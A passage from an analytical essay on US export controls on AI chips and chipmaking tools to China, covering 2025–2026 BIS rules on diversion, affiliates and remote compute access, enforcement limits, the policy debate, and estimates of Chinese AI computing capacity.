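For a time, Washington relied more on persuasion. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the US had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Then, in November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule and imposed a narrower requirement. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

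BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. The requirement excludes chips going to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States. This exclusion depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this part of the rule, while a Malaysian competitor needs one.

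The effect was immediate. Citing press reports, Nanos and colleagues say that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. Some of those servers were presumably for legitimate customers.

A list of five countries is much narrower than the whole world, but smugglers can move to a country that isn't on it. The November rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions or tighter export rules.

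### Subsidiaries of listed companies

A company on the Entity List can also buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025, BIS tried to prevent this with a rule on affiliates, which automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Exporters would have had to investigate who owned their customers instead of checking a list of names.

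The US suspended the affiliates rule that November as part of a trade truce in which China paused new controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. The suspension was for one year, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued it until 10 January 2027. The gap therefore remains open for now, although it is well known and the rule to close it is already written.

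For AI chips the gap is smaller, because a separate rule requires a licence for sales to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the buyer operates. A Chinese internet company therefore cannot avoid the licence requirement by having its Singapore branch buy H100s. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance on Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad. The suspension matters more for less advanced goods, such as factory equipment and parts, that BIS restricts mainly by naming the buyer.

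Neither rule works if exporters can't find out who is behind a company. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes a web of Megaspeed owners who may have ties to China.

### Tools for older factories

Chipmaking tools have leaked through gaps in the licensing rules as well as through smuggling. When BIS put SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on the Entity List in December 2020, its default was to deny licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Few tools meet that description, because many work for both old and new processes. By 2023, SMIC was making 7-nanometre phone chips for Huawei.

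The October 2022 controls on advanced factories and the Footnote 5 designations narrowed this opening. BIS also removed three companies from its Validated End-User programme in December 2024, as Friedman and O'Casey note. The programme lets approved foreign buyers receive certain goods without applying for a licence each time.

A Chinese company may run an older factory near an advanced one, so a seller has to judge where a machine will end up. Buyers also had time to stock up before the allied controls took full effect. In the first half of 2024, China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales, mostly older types. Denying China all of these machines would make evasion harder but enlarge the yard further.

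### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent the H100s they couldn't buy. Megaspeed, for example, installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

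The gap came from an old interpretation of "export". The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces it to a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. The interpretation made sense for ordinary cloud services, since nothing physical crossed a border, but a developer training an AI model needs the chips' calculations and has little reason to care where the chips are.

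The November 2026 rule restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power, but it does not treat renting in general as an export. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies from China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China.

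An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832, or about 760 H100s. About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s reach the same total. Megaspeed's imports were well over a hundred times the threshold. The threshold therefore exempts small cloud customers but covers clusters of the size a leading Chinese developer would want for training.

Morrison Foerster sets out several provisions that make the threshold harder to avoid:

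- Data centres count together if they are linked and share work as a single system.
- The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies after it has received the chips.
- An operator can't escape the rule by building the chips into a larger foreign-made product.

BIS will decide applications case by case, so this is not a complete ban. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

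Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, are exempt. BIS says they do not pose the same threat. The exemption spares a large commercial use of AI chips, but the same chips can train a language model, so the data centre has to know what its customer is running.

The rule has two other gaps. Its threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, so a Chinese company might rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. Slow links between the sites would make this a poor way to train a large model, but it would work much better for running a finished one, since separate clusters can answer separate users. The rule also covers only data centres outside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad.

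### Enforcement capacity

BIS had a budget of about $235 million in fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before. Its roughly 600 staff also handle controls on every other dual-use product, and only about a dozen officers are posted abroad to check where goods have gone. In the Supermicro case alone, prosecutors accuse employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, more than ten times the agency's annual budget.

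Inspecting a data centre doesn't always reveal whether servers have been smuggled out. Allen cites an investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines before an inspection. In the Megaspeed case, the government asked Nvidia to count the chips. Nvidia knows its products well, but it profits from selling them and has reason to hope that none are missing.

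The November rule adds to the work because BIS must review applications for five more countries and for data centres anywhere that serve large Chinese customers, and the monthly reports must be read. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS itself, wrote the rule. Gates's warning about limited attention applies here, although this time the extra paperwork concerns buyers and places where there is evidence of diversion.

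Large clusters of AI chips are easier to look for than most smuggled goods because they need buildings and a lot of electricity. Grunewald notes that the servers reportedly sent to one Bangkok firm in the Supermicro case would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts. Officials could have compared the order with the available power before the servers left the factory, which would have taken far less effort than tracing them afterwards.

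## Whether the yard grew too large, and what the controls achieved

The yard grows when the US restricts more items, denies the same items to more buyers and countries, or uses the restrictions for broader purposes. All three happened between 2018 and early 2025, and the US has since reversed some of that growth.

### More items, more buyers, broader purposes

The list of controlled items grew fastest under Biden, whose administration added AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022 and the trained weights of some AI models in January 2025. The US had never controlled weights before, as Steinfeld notes in *Chips, China and Choke Points* (2025).

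The list of restricted buyers was very short at first. In 2016 the Obama administration put the Chinese telecoms company ZTE on the Entity List for re-exporting goods to Iran, and the US removed it a year later. The US added Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, and Triolo counts more than a thousand Chinese firms added since 2022. Additions then slowed, and David Feith, a former White House and State Department official, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that the year's total was on track to be the lowest in a decade (Feith, 2026, *AI and the American Dream*).

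The purposes of the controls also broadened. The US restricted ZTE for breaking sanctions on Iran, and SMIC because officials worried about China's military modernisation. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the larger aim of pushing China back as far as possible while the US races towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Under the second Trump administration, the purpose became hard to identify. *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, from ITIF, another Washington think tank, criticises the controls because it is unclear whether they are meant to gain leverage in trade talks, raise revenue or preserve America's lead.

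This last kind of growth probably matters most, because the purpose of the controls determines what else belongs in the yard. A Chinese shopping company's data centre matters little if the aim is to keep chips out of weapons programmes, but if the aim is to lead in AI, every large cluster matters, including one rented in Malaysia.

The metaphor has also spread to policies that have little to do with selling chips. By 2024, according to Fulcrum's *The “Small Yard, High Fence” Mirage*, the US was restricting investment in Chinese technology, surveying where American companies bought older chips, and considering limits on Chinese vehicles and their parts.

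### Why it kept growing

One explanation for the yard's growth is that each leak leads to a new rule. This fits the November 2026 rule on rented computing power and the density threshold, which followed the A800. It doesn't fit the HBM restriction as well, because China was buying HBM openly and BIS restricted it after identifying another chokepoint.

John Lee, who wrote the Fulcrum piece, thinks Chinese progress leads the US to tighten its controls, just as leaks do. In October 2023 the US restricted some Dutch chipmaking machines that the Dutch government had left uncontrolled only months before. Huawei had just released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip, and Lee suggests that China's advances in chipmaking were the reason for the new restrictions. If officials tighten the rules both when China gets around them and when it succeeds without getting around them, it's hard to say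 what result would lead them to relax the rules.

Another explanation is that a general-purpose technology has no natural boundary. When Brookings collected reactions to Sullivan's April 2023 speech, Josh Gotbaum, a former Pentagon official, called the yard "hardly small" because the same AI techniques would go into weapons, electric cars and countless other products. That explains why officials can't find an obvious place to stop, but governments often draw somewhat arbitrary lines and keep to them, as they do with speed limits.

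The problem may be that BIS doesn't know what a given amount of computing power would let an army do. It seems to know the chips quite well, since it set a density threshold just low enough to cover the A100. Triolo says nobody did a cost-benefit analysis before the October 2022 controls, and he wants a standing panel of industry experts to keep the thresholds up to date. But chip engineers can't supply the military knowledge that BIS lacks.

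Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead explains the yard's growth better than any of these factors, because under that goal there is never a reason to lift controls on older products. It also helps explain why the yard began to shrink in 2025. The technology was as general as before and chips were still leaking, but President Trump had different priorities and allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200.

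### AI chips, memory and older chips under Sacks's tests

The claim that AI chips meet Sacks's military test is still a prediction. Triolo says there is no evidence that any armed force has gained a decisive new capability from an advanced generative model. Feith points to Israel's strikes on individual Iranian commanders in 2025 and Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers. Those are good examples of precise, data-heavy warfare, but they don't show that either country needed a huge cluster of AI chips.

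HBM's link to weapons is even less direct, since it is a component of a chip that might train a model that might guide a weapon. It easily passes the test of scarce knowledge. The test of an American lead is harder to apply, because two of the three main suppliers are South Korean. Seoul had already disagreed with Washington about the 2022 controls on memory factories, according to Triolo's earlier American Affairs essay, *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*.

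Even so, the HBM control may be one of the most effective. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could obtain enough processor dies for up to 1.5 million AI chips in 2025, but had enough memory to finish only 200,000 to 300,000. Sacks's first test and Sullivan's chokepoint test can therefore give opposite answers, because a component with no direct military use may be the easiest place to stop a rival.

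Older chips meet almost none of the criteria for export controls. Members of Congress have fairly called them the lifeblood of a modern economy and military, but Sacks's military test excludes things that everybody uses. Many countries know how to make them, and China makes them in enormous numbers. Refusing to sell chips to China also does not address the worry that America will come to depend on Chinese supplies.

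### The dispute over its size

Geoffrey Gertz argued in The New York Times that the policy's two goals conflicted and that Biden was falling short on both. He also predicted that Trump would use Biden's tools at full force. That prediction looked right for a few months in 2025, when Trump's administration blocked the H20 chip and restricted chip-design software, but it had reversed both decisions by August.

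Defenders of the controls think the conflict comes mostly from weak enforcement. *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, which the Asia Society published as a reply to Triolo, argues that the yard is about the right size and the fence is too low. It supports location checks on exported chips. If the US could confirm that chips sent to Singapore had stayed there, it could relax its licensing rules for the country. Location checks are a good answer to smuggling, but they would have done nothing about the A800 and the H20, which Nvidia sold legally and which prompted much of the growth in the rules.

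Triolo's main criticism is that the controls sped up Chinese self-reliance. A Chinese factory that can't buy American tools has to try Chinese ones, and its engineers help the toolmaker improve them. Memory factories are especially useful to Chinese toolmakers because they don't need the most advanced lithography, and toolmakers can apply what they learn there to logic chips. Triolo would lift the memory controls entirely and redefine "advanced" logic as something like 3 or 2 nanometres.

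Feith replies that China came to dominate batteries, solar power and drones without comparable American controls, and that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. On this view, relaxing the controls would help China build one.

That shows what the Chinese government wanted, but Triolo's argument is about customers. Chinese factories and internet companies preferred foreign products when they could get them, and the controls brought domestic suppliers customers that subsidies alone had not. Triolo seems right on this narrower point. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* also cites a study that found that controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. Those controls were much narrower than today's, however, and a company that invents more may still be unable to make advanced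 chips in large numbers.

ITIF wants to restore the small yard and make it very small. The US would ban all chip sales to organisations that threaten its security, such as those on the Entity List. Other Chinese companies could order any new chip after a fixed wait of perhaps six or twelve months. This would spare BIS from defining "advanced" and Nvidia from designing special chips for China. Restrictions on old products would expire automatically.

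But leading chips now appear about once a year, so China would be roughly one generation behind, a smaller gap than the "couple of generations" Sullivan considered inadequate. The Asia Society essay argues that a chip's age is the wrong measure, because Chinese companies mainly need large numbers of decent chips to serve their users. ITIF responds that sales to China pay for American research and keep Chinese chipmakers from gaining scale.

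In 2023 Oren Cass, then head of the conservative think tank American Compass, thought the yard had been too small from the start. He told Brookings that economic ties with China would damage American liberty and prosperity even if China disarmed tomorrow, because American firms would have to compete with subsidised rivals and please the Communist Party to make money there. Controls limited to military technologies would therefore not address his concern. But Gotbaum noted that the US depends heavily on trade and that some critical materials were available only from China.

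### Beijing's objections and its mineral controls

Chinese leaders reject the claim that the controls are narrow. In April 2024, Xi Jinping told Biden that they were an effort to "suppress China's trade and technology development", according to American Affairs. When BIS issued its rule on rented computing power in November 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce said the US was interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries (Tao 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, in the state-run Global Times). The ministry has a point about the rule's scope, since the rule can determine whether a Malaysian data centre may serve a Chinese customer.

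China has also imposed export controls of its own. By late 2024 it had tightened controls on exports of gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, some of which chipmakers need. On 4 April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets that contain them. It expanded the licensing requirements that October and then suspended the expansion.

Triolo presents China's rare-earth controls as a consequence of the small-yard policy. This is only partly convincing for the April controls, because President Trump had announced tariffs on most of the world two days earlier. But China expanded its controls in October soon after the affiliates rule, and in that case Chinese pressure did get the US to loosen a control.

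The United States and China now both face military risks. Triolo says that all American missile guidance systems contain rare-earth magnets and replacing the Chinese supply will take years. A senior Chinese trade official said in October 2025 that China could not have its rare earths "coming back to us in missile guidance systems". Sullivan had defended the American controls in much the same way.

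### What American firms lost

The most careful estimate of the cost comes from Crosignani and Silva, economists in the Federal Reserve system, and their co-authors. They studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers stopped selling to those customers, as the government intended, but had trouble finding new ones. Together they lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. In an earlier version of the study, the economists also found that suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers the government had not targeted, so the rules also reduced trade they did not prohibit.

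The $130 billion figure is based on "abnormal" stock returns, which are movements in a company's share price that the wider market's movements don't explain. It therefore measures what investors expected the controls to cost, and actual lost sales could be higher or lower. The study is about controls on selected Chinese firms, so it doesn't estimate the cost of the thresholds on AI chips.

In AI chips, Nvidia has lost much of its share of the Chinese market. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says the company had about 95 percent of that market before the controls, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), citing the research firm IDC, reports a share of 34 percent by the first half of 2026. Beijing's preference for Chinese chips accounts for some of the loss.

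Lost market share also overstates lost revenue. McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls, but that it can now barely meet American demand. When factories are fully booked, chips that can't be sold in China can be sold in the United States instead. Chips designed for China, such as the H20, are harder to redirect. The Institute for Progress (IFP) counted pending Chinese orders for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion.

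American toolmakers have a better case against the controls than Nvidia does, since Dutch and Japanese competitors can pick up some of the business they lose in China. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China was still the world's largest market for chipmaking equipment despite the restrictions.

### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier, according to IDC. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC follows increased their shipments. Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent to 678,000. That total is surprisingly high given how few H200s had arrived by then, so many of the chips were presumably weaker models or came through unofficial channels.

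IDC's numbers and Feith's Senate testimony that Huawei was falling further behind can both be true, because IDC counts chips sold in China, whatever their power, while Feith compares computing power produced for the whole world. He cites an IFP estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Huawei is gaining customers at home, but Nvidia is increasing both the number and the power of its chips much faster than Huawei is.

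In December 2025, McGuire forecast that Huawei would make one million AI chips in 2026 in his middle case and two million in a deliberately generous case. At the rate of the first half of 2026, Huawei would ship about 1.14 million chips that year. Even in the generous case, it would produce only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

China's own manufacturing may be weaker than the shipments suggest. TSMC made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls, and some recent Huawei chips may contain them. The Asia Society essay cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent and yields only about a third as many working chips. But McGuire bases his forecasts on company roadmaps and assumes that SMIC will remain unable to move beyond 7 nanometres.

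### How much computing power Chinese developers have

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, and their share was falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone held around 25 percent, the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, which implies that the Chinese companies together held the equivalent of roughly one million.

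This leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Two analysts reached almost the same figure without sharing their numbers beforehand, one by adding up supply and the other by estimating demand. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million in 2025.

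China's use of rented foreign computing capacity was growing quickly before the November 2026 rule. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), summarising a South China Morning Post report, put this capacity at one million H100-equivalents in 2026 and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The rule should prevent much of that increase if BIS enforces it well.

Because of the shortage, the Chinese developer Zhipu had to limit daily new sign-ups for its coding product to a fifth of their previous level, and DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint. Feith takes such complaints as a sign that the controls are working. The complaints are decent evidence of this, though American developers complain of shortages too.

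The effect on the quality of Chinese models is much less clear. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the US and its allies as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing but puts China level with them in AI models. The Asia Society essay concedes that Chinese labs have built competitive models with far less computing power, but argues that serving them to the world is harder. Training has not become easy, however. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese chips now have more than half of the domestic market but have not displaced Nvidia in training the most advanced models. Even in the Global Times, the industry analyst Xiang Ligang said the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time".

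Nobody can say exactly how much the controls slowed Chinese labs, because there is no way to observe what they would have built with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. A military effect is even harder to show, because a national shortage can hurt companies that serve hundreds of millions of people while an army that needs a few thousand chips takes them from a stock of millions. Feith himself cites a Reuters report that two universities close to the Chinese military bought restricted servers. The evidence that the controls have limited China's AI industry is therefore much better than the evidence that they have served their original justification, keeping chips from China's armed forces.

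### The gap in 2030

In December 2026, Rhodium Group projected how many times more computing power the US would have than Chinese firms under two policies. Under a transactional policy, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, Washington restricts remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

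| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The projection compares all the computing power installed in the US with everything available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It assumes that American companies keep building data centres quickly and that the government can close the routes it decides to close. Even the transactional policy requires an end to smuggling and unregulated renting, since Chinese companies would have little reason to accept a deal if they could get the chips anyway. The figures also measure quantity, so they don't capture improvements that let developers do more with the same chips.

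In both 2030 columns, strict enforcement leaves a wider gap between the US and China than a transactional policy does, but each column assumes the same Chinese production under both policies. Triolo and Huang argue that strict controls would make Chinese production grow faster. If they are right, the proper comparison is between a transactional policy with slow Chinese growth and strict enforcement with fast growth. The gap is fivefold in both cases, so the stricter policy would have gained the US nothing by 2030. If Feith is right that China will push its chip industry equally hard under either policy, strict enforcement widens the gap whether Chinese production grows slowly or quickly.

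In any case, the gap in 2027 is much larger under strict enforcement, because Chinese factories can't expand quickly enough to replace the lost imports and rentals. How much that matters depends on whether the next few years of AI development are decisive. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is that fear of Chinese retaliation keeps Washington from committing to either policy, while Beijing continues to replace American chips.
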